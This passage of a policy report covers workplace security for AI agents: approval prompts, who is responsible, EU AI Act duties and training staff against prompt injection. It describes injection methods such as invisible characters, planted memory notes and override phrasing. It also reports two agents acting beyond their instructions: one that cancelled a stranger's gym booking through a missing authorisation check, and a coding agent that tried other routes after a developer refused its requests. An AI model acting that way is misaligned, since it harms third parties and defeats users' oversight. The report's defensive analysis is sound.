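The prompt is only as accurate as the record behind it, and a confident but wrong summary could mislead people. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately with two small models under attack. When the software could block actions on its own, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed only four fewer legitimate jobs. But when records were incomplete, blocking everything uncertain cut the share of legitimate jobs completed to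 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also say whether the user can reverse the action and how. They also report that one developer refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The developer could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. A prompt could offer separate refusal buttons for "find another way" and "do not do this at all".

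Users can't see some dangers in an approval prompt. If an attacker can hide data in invisible characters, software should strip those characters from outgoing messages before the user sees the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also note that checking an email is much harder through a voice assistant or a watch than on a desktop screen, so a firm could delay such approvals until the user is back at a desk.

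### An accounts clerk's assistant

Suppose the clerk's assistant can take twelve kinds of action, takes 180 actions a day in total, and at first asks permission for each one. The volumes below are invented, but the method works with a firm's own numbers. A separate model without tools reads each invoice and returns only the supplier, order number, date and amount.

| Action | Times a day | Control after sorting | Clerk's prompts |
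|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and supplier mail | 40 | Allowed, through the model without tools | 0 |
| Look up orders and supplier records | 40 | Allowed, read-only | 0 |
| Save copies in the invoice folder | 30 | Allowed; the folder keeps old versions | 0 |
| Enter draft invoices in the ledger | 30 | Allowed; drafts trigger no payment | 0 |
| Draft replies to suppliers | 12 | Allowed; nothing leaves the firm | 0 |
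| Send a standard payment-status reply | 10 | Fixed rule: set wording, address on record | 0 |
| Message a colleague | 8 | Automated review, which refers one to the clerk | 1 |
| Send any other email outside | 5 | Clerk approves | 5 |
| Prepare the day's payment batch | 1 | Clerk approves | 1 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 1 | Clerk approves, then a supervisor phones the supplier | 1 |
| Release payments | 1 | Blocked; authorised staff use the bank's own system | 0 |
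| Delete records or give someone access | 2 | Blocked; the assistant's login lacks the right | 0 |
| **Total** | **180** | | **8** |

The clerk's prompts fall from 180 a day to eight, and the supervisor gets one. People typically spent 33 seconds on Hossain and colleagues' most informative prompt. At that rate, 180 prompts would take the clerk about 100 minutes a day, and eight would take less than five. With so few prompts, the firm can show full details in each one.

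Most of the reduction in prompts comes from access limits and fixed rules; automated review spares the clerk only seven. The remaining risk is also easier to locate. A false invoice can still put a wrong amount in a draft, so ordinary software should compare each amount with the purchase order and list every mismatch at the top of the payment batch. Without that comparison, the clerk would face one large decision in place of 30 small ones and couldn't realistically check it.

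The clerk may complain about the blocked actions, particularly if someone used to release payments by asking the assistant. Releasing a payment now takes a few minutes in the bank's system. That is reasonable for an action that can empty the firm's account and that nobody can reliably reverse.

### Signs that the sorting has failed

A near-total approval rate, like the 97% in Claude Code, is the easiest sign to measure that approval prompts are doing little for security. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, or they may rarely see anything harmful. In either case, the firm should allow harmless actions by a fixed rule and see whether people review the remaining prompts more carefully.

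Growing "always allow" lists are a later sign, because users create them to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that in mid-2026 the share of Claude Code's command-line users with a rule approving some shell commands was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but leaves them in the settings, so they apply again when the user changes mode. Administrators should delete these broad rules and give any new exception an expiry date.

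A long record of approvals is also a bad basis for new rules. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. If users approve 97% of requests, a program that always predicts approval will be right 97% of the time but will never block an action.

When users switch off the checks, the firm should find out which approval prompts led them to do so before it blames them. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue from these prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. An administrator can lock the setting, but if the same prompts keep interrupting the same work, users will probably go back to approving them unread or move the work to a tool the firm does not control.

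## Dividing responsibility between worker, employer and supplier

An employee can fairly be held responsible for a security decision only if they have the knowledge and time to make it well and the power to act on it. Suppliers' advice to users often assumes all three. Courts have so far held the business that deployed the system responsible, but that business still has to decide what to expect of its staff.

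### What AI tools ask of an employee

Employees without a security role used to have a few security duties, such as choosing good passwords, being wary of strange emails and keeping confidential papers inside the firm. AI tools add four more: judging what an assistant may safely read, choosing what to share with it, setting its permissions and supervising what it does. Even employees who have never managed anyone may now direct software that acts in their name.

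| Duty | Does the employee know enough? | Is there time? | Can the employee act on the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sources | Partly: they know whether a message is normal for that sender, but cannot see hidden text | Seconds per item | Partly: they can leave a file unopened, but an assistant may read new mail automatically |
| Choosing what to share | Mostly: they know what the document is for, but perhaps not the terms of the account | Usually, since they choose the moment | Yes, if an approved tool can do the job |
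| Setting permissions | Rarely: a connector's login may cover far more than its name suggests | Yes, since settings seldom change | Partly: widening access is often easier than narrowing it |
| Supervising an agent | Partly: they know what they asked for, but not what a technical step will do | Little, if the agent is to save any work | Partly: they can stop the agent, but may be unable to undo what it has done |

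Employees do best on questions about their own work and worst on questions about the software. An employer can therefore expect a purchasing manager to know that a supplier's price list is confidential, but not to know which folders a connector's access token opens.

### What each party tells users to do

OpenAI also says users should watch an agent when it works on a sensitive site, such as a bank's, and compares this to keeping both hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. On some sites, the company's browser enforces this by pausing the agent when the user switches to another tab. The browser has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts.

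It is reasonable to ask employees to use logged-out mode, because it takes one decision at the start of the job and doesn't require them to recognise an attack. Watching the agent takes as long as the task itself, so it uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save. It may also achieve little, since few people in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed that their agent was compromised.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says responsibility for agent security is shared among developers, the deployers who serve agents to users, tool suppliers, outside sites that agents visit, and users. Users acquire agents and decide what to use them for, and the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. The Forum says guidance should fit what each party controls, and that users need help to understand the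 risks and to grant and withdraw permissions.

This description of users suits a consumer who installs an agent at home. In a firm, the employer usually acquires the agent and the employee only uses it, so much of what the Forum assigns to users belongs to the employer. Some practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. In the Forum's example, connecting an assistant to a mailbox can provide all three at once. The Forum suggests removing one of them for riskier uses, for instance by allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. An employee may see only a "connect" button, but an administrator can set that limit for everyone.

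The Forum also concedes that some users may click through approvals without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. The admission is notable because the Forum's members sell products that rely on such approvals.

The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, addresses developers, vendors and operators, and has no section for ordinary staff. Under the guidance, system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Organisations should also state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk, and clearly assign responsibility for errors.

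The agencies illustrate the problem with a group of agents that approve payments. One agent plans the work, another retrieves the records and a third makes the payment. If the payment is wrong, the logs may be in several places and no single decision explains the error. An investigator may then hold the employee who clicked the last approval responsible, because theirs is the only human name in the record. Naming an owner before the agents start work makes that less likely.

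OpenAI asks the most of users and the agencies ask the least, partly because OpenAI was writing for anyone with a ChatGPT account and the agencies were writing for organisations. An employer that copies consumer advice into its staff handbook can give employees duties that the agencies assign to the organisation. The agencies' advice is not easy to follow either, because they say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the uses firms buy them for.

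### The dispute over loading security onto users

Security specialists were arguing about users' responsibility long before language models. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse studied how people handled passwords at work, using 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews. They found that people who broke password rules often did so because the rules didn't fit their work or because nobody had explained the threat, although many security departments regarded users as careless. For example, someone who has to remember many frequently changing passwords will probably write them down. Adams and Sasse wanted security departments to talk to users and design around their work, but they did not argue that users have no duties.

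Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ignoring security advice is often economically rational. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it every day, while only a few would ever have been victims. Herley estimated that if American internet users spent one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses.

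The same calculation for the hypothetical firm of 1,000 employees gives a less certain answer. If each employee spends one minute a day checking outside items before an assistant reads them, at three seconds per item, the checks take about 4,200 hours a year and cost about $208,000 at $50 an hour. Suppose they stop 13.6% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, which is the share of dangerous commands that people refused in Anthropic's experiment. If three attacks a year would succeed without the checks, the firm pays roughly $500,000 for each one it stops. If only one would succeed every twenty years, it pays about $31 million.

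IBM's average of $4.99 million per breach lies between the two, so the minute might be worth spending on a weak assistant but would be wasted on a strong one. However, most injections would probably cost less than the breaches in IBM's study. Three seconds is too short to find hidden text, so 13.6% is a high estimate.

The usual reply to Adams, Sasse and Herley is that some security decisions can't be taken away from users, because only users know what they intended. Software can check that a recipient is on the supplier list, but it can't determine whether the purchasing manager meant to send the supplier this file. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments support this reply: some assistants overstepped much less often when the user stated that outside messages needed sign-off.

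The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Herley counted the effort of having everyone look for rare attacks, whereas the reply is about knowledge that users already have and can give in a sentence. An employer can accept both by asking staff to state what they want and what the limits are, and using software to search for hostile text.

### What EU law asks of the employer

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them in their work. An employer that gives its staff a chatbot is a deployer. Article 4 deals with AI literacy, the skills and understanding people need to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise the risks. It covers contractors as well as employees, and ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. Lawmakers have changed its wording, after considering a weaker version.

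| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, applied from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" |
| European Commission's draft, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to develop literacy |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |

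Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces the original text of Article 4. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text, which adds that employers need not guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy. It also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance.

Lawmakers justified the change by arguing that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller firms. The German employers' confederation wanted to go further. BDA's *AI at work* (2026) called for Article 4 to be deleted, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and that businesses already train staff in their own interest. IBM found that 35% of breached organisations had no AI policy, which gives some reason to doubt that businesses already provide this training, although a firm can train people without a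 policy.

Trade unions objected to the Commission's draft. Aida Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute wrote in Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the draft removed "a concrete legal hook" for workers and unions to demand literacy measures. Education unions made a similar complaint in ETUCE's *Stop the Rollback*. The final text largely meets this objection because it returns the duty to the employer. When Parliament adopted its version, the European Trade Union Confederation acknowledged that Parliament had kept the duty, according to a statement on industriAll Europe's website. The confederation still wants a separate law on AI at work, with a right for workers to challenge and overturn automated decisions.

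Employees have lost a standard to measure their training against. Under the old text, a worker could argue that a half-hour video had not produced sufficient literacy. Now the employer can answer that the video was a measure to support literacy. The loss is modest, since the old duty required only the employer's best efforts and never defined "sufficient".

Neither version gives employees time to learn. ETUC's *Right to training missing from ‘Union of Skills’* separately calls for a binding right to training within working hours.

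The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *AI literacy* that employers need no certificates, standard courses or AI officer. But it warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results, and recommends that employers keep records of what they did. An employer that blames an untrained employee for an agent's mistake may therefore be providing evidence of its own breach.

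The Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This comes close to the test of knowledge, time and power, since a person without authority to overrule the system doesn't qualify. Article 26 covers software that evaluates job candidates, such as the recruiter's tool that scored CVs, but not most office assistants.

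According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), employers now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, to prepare for this duty if they use AI for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, so a recruitment tool that a firm buys in 2026 may never come under the rule. The firm would still be wise to give the recruiter the authority to overrule the tool.

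### Who is liable and who can be disciplined

An employer is often liable for what its employees do at work, but generally not when an employee goes off, in the old legal phrase, "on a frolic of their own". In *Agentic AI*, the law firm Mallesons doubts that the same defence would work in Australia for a business whose AI agent exceeds its instructions. It points out that an AI agent is an IT system, and neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense. The firm knew of no Australian case specifically about AI agents, and it advises organisations to assume that they will be liable for whatever theirs do.

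The closest precedent is a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for misleading statements by the chatbot on its website. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument. Astris Law also cites an Australian case in which the travel site Trivago was penalised $44.7 million for conduct that included the way its algorithm ranked hotels. Both cases concerned misleading information given to customers rather than an unauthorised action by an agent, so they suggest how a court might approach such an action but do not settle the matter.

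Contracts with suppliers are unlikely to protect the employer much. A supplier's terms don't bind an injured outsider or a regulator, and they usually shift the risk of the agent's output onto the employer. Morrissey, Mellifont and Maxwell note that Australian courts have not yet tested whether such clauses are enforceable, and that the rules on unfair contract terms could limit them. The employer's best chance to improve these terms is before it signs.

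An employer can be liable to a customer without having grounds to discipline the employee who was using the agent, because discipline normally depends on the employee being at fault and liability can exist without that. In Britain, for example, a tribunal reviewing a dismissal for misconduct asks whether the employer genuinely believed that the employee was to blame, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. An employer whose logs don't separate the employee's instructions from the agent's own steps would struggle to show reasonable grounds.

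Even with good logs, a missed warning is weak evidence of misconduct. An employer that punishes someone for approving a dangerous command is holding them to a standard that most of Anthropic's professional testers failed, and will probably discourage others from reporting their mistakes. Discipline is easier to defend for knowing acts, such as widening an agent's access against a clear rule, continuing to use it after seeing it misbehave, or hiding the result.

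### The gym-booking incident

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked his personal AI assistant, built with the agent software OpenClaw, to book his gym classes. The agent told him it had found a way to book much further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks" on cancelling other people's reservations. The agent had tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation had gone through, moving Andrew up to third.

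Information Age reports that Andrew asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't add the person back. He later had the agent write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

There are reasons to be cautious about the story. Many readers were sceptical because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. The accounts also differ on how far ahead the agent booked, which was several weeks in the passage Schneier quotes but months beyond the limit in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Still, the story is technically plausible, and it is a useful test of who should answer for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

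Andrew's question did not authorise the agent to remove anyone. Moving up a list puts other people further down, but they don't have to lose their place. He also had no way of knowing that the booking system lacked a basic check. But the agent had already told him it could get around the gym's limit, and he then asked it for another advantage over other members. It would be unfair to blame him for that first surprise, but he bears some responsibility for continuing after it.

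The supplier of the booking software could have prevented the cancellation most reliably, by having the software check that whoever cancels a reservation owns it. That check would also have stopped any other agent or dishonest member from cancelling someone else's reservation. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the fragile system was the "real risk", and that the AI had only found the flaw faster than a person would.

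The makers of the agent also bear some responsibility. Trying out a suspected flaw on a stranger's reservation is harmful even when it works. The agent could first have warned Andrew that this would cancel another member's reservation and that it might be unable to restore it, and he could have decided in seconds whether to go ahead. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said that any agent software could do the same and that the latest models from top laboratories would usually refuse. If so, users' protection depends heavily on which model they choose. Shafiabady said OpenClaw lacked strong guardrails of its own.

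The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded with advice for individuals, online services and software developers, but none specifically for companies that make agents. It told individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review their actions, especially where other people might be affected. Booking a gym class seems low-risk. Andrew could have followed the advice on choosing tasks and still harmed a stranger, because the risk came from what the agent could reach.

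Suppose instead that an employee of the 1,000-person firm asks its assistant for a place at a sold-out trade conference, and the assistant cancels a stranger's registration. The firm should be responsible to the stranger, because it chose the assistant and gave it access to outside sites. It can then make a claim against the assistant's supplier if the contract allows. The conference organiser should fix its website. The employee should tell the firm promptly and honestly what happened. The firm could fairly discipline the employee only if the employee had seen the assistant break the site's rules and asked it to continue.

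### Duties by party

| Party | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | State the task and its limits | Nobody else knows what the employee intended |
| Employee | Use approved tools, and ask when unsure whether a document may be shared | The employee chooses what to share and knows what it is for |
| Employee | Stop the agent and report anything unexpected | The employee may see it first, while someone can still reverse it |
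| Line manager | Allow working time for training and for checking an agent's work | An employee judged only on speed will skip both |
| Employer | Choose the tools and negotiate their terms | An employee can't compare suppliers or change a contract |
| Employer | Limit access and decide which actions need approval | The limits still hold when the employee is tired or deceived |
| Employer | Name an owner for each agent and record who asked for what | Otherwise the blame may fall on whoever clicked last |
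| Employer | Put right any harm to outsiders | It chose the agent, benefits from it and will probably be liable |
| Supplier of the assistant | Make the model resist injections, and ask before it affects other people | Only the supplier can change the model and how it asks |
| Supplier of the assistant | Show permissions accurately and make them easy to withdraw | Neither employee nor employer can control access they can't see |
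| Outside service | Check that each requester has the right to make each change | This stops dishonest people as well as badly behaved agents |

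## Training staff and testing whether it works

Training can teach staff which security duties are theirs, but large field trials suggest that it changes their knowledge far more than their behavior. The best of these trials concern phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into clicking a link or entering a password. There appears to be no comparable trial of training against prompt injection. Employers therefore have to judge how much of the phishing evidence applies to AI assistants, then test their own courses.

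### What phishing training achieves

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The organisation randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. When someone clicked the link in the email, the training opened immediately, or, for the control group, only an error page appeared. On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

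The wording of the email mattered much more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once. The organisation also required an annual security course, and people who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier.

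An earlier trial had an even worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent them eight simulated phishing emails. Half the employees were shown a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often. One reason may be that the page made some employees feel safe, as 43% of the questionnaire respondents who remembered it said it had.

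One explanation for these weak results is that few people read the material. In the San Diego trial, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed 24% of them. Staff who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later, which Ho and colleagues take as a sign that such exercises may help. However, people who finish a voluntary exercise may already be more careful than those who close it.

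Making the exercises compulsory did not help in a trial at an American financial technology firm. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared about 6,000 employees who had to watch lectures with about 6,000 who also had to work through interactive examples. Each person later received one simulated email. The two groups were large enough to reveal a difference of roughly 1.5 percentage points in clicks, but there was no significant effect. The untrained control group had only 462 people, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of training as small as the one in San Diego.

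*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) concludes that phishing training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some of those who failed received training, while others received only a message warning of consequences if they kept failing. Both groups improved, and the warning worked at least as well as the training. Training delivered a day later worked equally well, and making it compulsory for the people who failed most often brought no significant improvement.

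The same pattern appears across security training. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies and found that training improved knowledge and attitudes by 1.02 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people. The effect on behaviour was only 0.36 standard deviations, and its margin of error includes zero. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that the field had become very good at changing the precursors of secure behaviour, but not the behaviour itself.

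### Staff as an alarm system

The results for reporting are more encouraging, although little of this is due to training. In their first trial, Lain and colleagues gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Roughly 10% of the reports on a simulated email came within five minutes of its delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees were still using the button at a steady rate after 15 months. In the last five months, their reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns.

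The extra work was manageable. About 68% of the reports were accurate, and software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department with one or two a day to check by hand.

Rozema and Davis studied reporting, which Ho and colleagues did not, and found that training had no significant effect on it, even though the interactive exercises had encouraged people to use the report button. But in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group, someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it. A prompt report can therefore protect colleagues even when training has not made the average employee better at spotting phishing.

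### What researchers have tested with AI

The few recent trials of AI training have measured quiz scores and opinions. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) randomly assigned 151 American adults to a three-minute lesson on either AI-enabled threats or ordinary topics such as passwords and backups. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the group taught about AI threats scored 65.3%, compared with 57.4% for the other group. On the questions about detecting threats, the gap was four points and could be due to chance. Aydin did not observe the participants at work or test them again later.

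*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training. Their AI literacy scores rose to 55.2, compared with 51.4 in a control group, but the study was about AI persuasion, not prompt injection. *TrainShield* (2026) tested software that gives people a short security lesson when they do something risky. After about two weeks, its 18 testers gave it average ratings of 3.9 to 4.4 out of five, but the study had no control group.

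Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised assistants comes closest to measuring behaviour. Among people who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed an attack. That rose to 20% among people who saw a reminder beside every answer, and 25% among those interrupted by an alert when the output looked suspicious. But the experiment tested warnings rather than training, and the alert depended on software detecting that something was wrong. People who missed the attack despite a warning often trusted the assistant more afterwards, much like the employees who found the phishing page reassuring.

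Li and colleagues recommend a "security flight simulator", where users can experience an attack safely. Over 90% of the people who noticed an attack after seeing one of the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future, but they were a minority and were only stating an intention. In the same experiment, people who said beforehand that they often checked AI output were no better at noticing attacks than people who said they rarely did.

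### How far the phishing results carry over

An employee can examine the sender and link in a phishing email before deciding whether to click, but has nothing comparable to examine with a hidden injection. If months of practice at spotting visible clues reduce failures by less than two percentage points, lessons in recognising hidden text are unlikely to do better.

Other parts of the phishing evidence probably do apply. Staff will be just as busy and just as likely to close a training page without reading it. Even after training, a well-made attack will still fool more people than a crude one. Reminders may also help for a while.

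Reporting transfers less well from phishing to AI assistants, because an assistant can carry out an injected instruction within seconds of reading it, while a phishing email often sits in an inbox for minutes or hours before someone clicks. A report may therefore come too late for the first victim, though it could still protect colleagues who haven't opened the same document.

The trials provide little evidence on habits that don't require anyone to recognise an attack, such as opening outside documents in a session that has no access to company mail. These habits could work better than phishing training, because they protect people even when they don't notice the attack. They could also fail, because they take daily effort and people rarely see the benefit.

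### Why "spot the malicious prompt" is a weak goal

Some official advice still relies on staff recognizing suspicious prompts. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, for example, recommends training staff to be cautious of prompts that ask a model to ignore its instructions or disclose secrets. It also recommends human review of sensitive actions and tight limits on what the model can access, which protect better because they don't depend on the attacker's wording.

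Memorising typical injection phrases will rarely help employees, because most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible, and attackers can make visible ones read like normal office mail. Employees who have learned to expect crude wording may even trust a polite message more.

Training employees to spot attacks can also shift blame onto them. After employees take a course on malicious prompts, a manager may treat a missed injection as carelessness, even if the text was invisible.

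Training is more useful when it teaches staff the visible signs of a possible attack. The Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) lists output that doesn't fit the task, strangely enthusiastic recommendations, unexplained conclusions and unexpected requests for information or permissions. A well-made attack won't show these signs, and a model error can produce any of them. But employees don't have to tell an attack from an error, because the right response to both is to stop and ask.

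### What to teach

A course can start with situations employees will recognise and teach one action for each. The examples below use the purchasing manager at the 1,000-person firm.

| When | What to do | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's brochure needs summarising | Open it in a session with no access to mail, shared files or saved logins | An injection has little to steal or change |
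| The assistant is about to start a job | Name the task, the files and the recipients, and say what needs approval | The assistant has less reason to act on a request in a document |
| A "summarise with AI" button has opened the assistant, or a month has passed | Read the saved memory and delete any note that looks unfamiliar | A planted note stops influencing later answers |
| The assistant, or something in its answer, asks for a password, code or new permission | Refuse, and check the request through another channel | A deceived assistant gains no further access |
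| The answer doesn't fit the task, or the assistant does something unexpected | Stop, keep the conversation and report it | The security team can warn others while the evidence still exists |

The evidence for these habits is uneven. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian showed that assistants overstepped less often when their instructions stated a limit, but they wrote the instructions themselves, so nobody knows whether trained employees would write equally effective ones. The case for separate sessions rests on the principle of least privilege, and no trial has measured how many employees would still use them after six months.

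The employer can make each habit easier or unnecessary. If staff need eight clicks to open a session without company access, few will do it for a two-page brochure. A button labelled "open outside document" would probably help more than a lesson, and a rule that opened such sessions automatically would help more than the button.

The course should also teach checks that people can finish quickly. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, an interrupting alert raised the share of people who noticed an attack from 6% to 40% when the task was to produce a cover letter, which is easy to look over. The share rose only from 8% to 15% when the task was to compare travel options. A purchasing manager could check one price in the assistant's summary against the original quotation, but won't redo the whole comparison.

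### Different lessons for different jobs

General staff need little beyond the five habits. They don't need to know how a model breaks text into tokens or the names researchers give to different kinds of injection. A short session in the product they use, with a practice request for access that they should refuse, would be closer to their work than a video about AI threats. The San Diego results are also a reason to avoid long pages of advice that people can close.

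People who build or configure agents need to learn about access. Many of them don't consider themselves developers, such as an office manager who connects an assistant to a shared mailbox. They should practise removing permissions that a job doesn't need, separating the ability to read outside material from the ability to send, and testing whether a setting blocks what it is supposed to block. The Ohio Employer Law Blog also advises employers to test their own AI workflows with simple injections. Builders should run these tests on a copy of the workflow that contains invented data.

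The IT department needs this training too. Li and colleagues found that among participants who had seen only the general notice, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of other users.

Managers need to practise different decisions, such as how to respond when an employee admits a mistake and whether a deadline leaves enough time to check an agent's work. They also approve payments and contracts, which makes them likely targets for a slanted recommendation. They should learn to ask what a recommendation relies on besides the assistant's answer.

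### The objection that awareness training repeats old mistakes

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser argues in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that companies are about to repeat an old mistake. For years they told staff to be suspicious of links and attachments that their work required, which demanded constant vigilance but gave them no procedure to follow. Telling them to "be careful with AI" requires the same vigilance, which is even harder to maintain because employees trust a tool that helps them every day. When the tool misleads someone, the company's records may show only that the employee took the action.

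Zeltser proposes teaching employees to contact the security team when an AI tool recommends something unusual or suggests bypassing a process. The company would also require confirmation of high-impact actions and record what the AI suggested. Its exercises would measure whether people reported odd behaviour rather than whether an attack fooled them.

The best reply is that reminders change behaviour somewhat, and cheaply. Both the San Diego trial and the later trial by Lain and colleagues found small improvements. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, which describes a laboratory study, also reports that simulated phishing with brief training can change behaviour without harming wellbeing. A one-minute monthly reminder would take the firm of 1,000 about 200 working hours a year, or $10,000 at $50 an hour. An hour-long annual course would cost $50,000 in working time alone.

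Zeltser's alternative is also a form of training, and no test has shown that it works either. The exercises that Rozema and Davis studied taught a specific procedure, pressing the report button, but reporting did not rise significantly. In the first trial by Lain and colleagues, employees who were told that they had correctly reported a bad email went on to report more, which suggests that replying to reports may work better. However, these employees had already shown that they could recognise a bad email, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the replies.

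Zeltser's procedure also requires the employee to notice that a recommendation is unusual, and a slanted comparison of suppliers may look normal. The firm can avoid this problem by tying the procedure to the type of action. For example, staff could phone the supplier about every change of bank details, whether or not anything seems wrong. With that change, Zeltser's approach is more promising than general warnings. The reply justifies a short reminder but not a long course.

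### What a lower failure rate achieves

Suppose 50 employees receive the same hostile document, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing something that lets the attack succeed. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If training cuts the individual rate to 5%, that chance is still 92.3%, but the expected number of failures falls from 5 to 2.5.

| Individual failure rate | Chance of at least one failure among 50 | Expected failures |
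|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 5 |
| 8.3% | 98.7% | 4.15 |
| 5% | 92.3% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 0.5 |

The second row uses the 1.7-point improvement from San Diego, which is more realistic to hope for than a halving. Even at a rate of 1%, far better than any of these trials achieved, the attacker has a good chance of succeeding.

The value of this improvement depends on whether the damage grows with the number of failures. If each failure exposes only that employee's mailbox, training 50 people to fail half as often leaves the firm with two or three fewer mailboxes to investigate. The same training hardly helps if one failure gives the attacker an administrator's password, and the firm then needs limits that still work when someone fails.

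The same calculation favours the firm when applied to reporting, because one report may be enough. If each of the 50 has a 5% chance of reporting the document, the firm has a 92.3% chance of receiving at least one report. At 10%, the chance is 99.5%.

Hidden attacks would produce fewer reports. If 8.6% of people noticed something, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, and a quarter of those reported it, the chance of at least one report from 50 people would be about 66%. That estimate may be too high, because the researchers asked participants directly whether they had seen anything unusual and counted "unsure" as noticing.

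These figures again assume independence, and if the attack leaves no visible trace, all 50 may miss it together.

### Testing a course

An employer can't judge a course by comparing people who took it with people who didn't. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that employees often receive training because they did something risky, so a simple comparison can make a useful course look harmful. A voluntary course may instead attract careful people, which can make it look more effective than it is. Comparing failure rates before and after the course isn't enough either, because an easier second test would also lower the rate.

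Random assignment solves these problems. The firm of 1,000 could teach the five habits to 500 employees now and to the other 500 after the test. In the meantime, the second group could take a basic AI lesson of the same length, which would also help an EU employer meet its duty to support AI literacy. If colleagues are likely to share what they learn, the firm can randomly assign whole teams rather than individuals, though it then needs more people for an equally reliable result.

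The firm should measure a baseline before anyone takes the course. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long phishing study that did this, varied the sending times and never showed anyone the same email twice. The firm should tell staff that exercises will take place during the year, but not when.

The simulated injection has to be harmless and should look the same to everyone. A real hidden instruction would meet neither condition, because the model might follow it for some employees and ignore it for others. The firm can instead script what the employee sees, much as Anthropic did when it changed only the text of a command on the screen. The employee uses a copy of the assistant that holds invented data and asks it to summarize a supplier's brochure. The assistant then requests access to the payroll folder, which it plainly doesn't need for the task. If the employee agrees,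 the software records the choice but doesn't grant access.

Some employees should instead see a request that the task does require, such as access to the folder with the supplier's previous quotations. Without this comparison, a course that taught people to refuse every request would get a perfect score.

The firm should record what people do:

- whether they opened the brochure in the restricted session
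- whether they granted the unnecessary access, and whether they refused the necessary one
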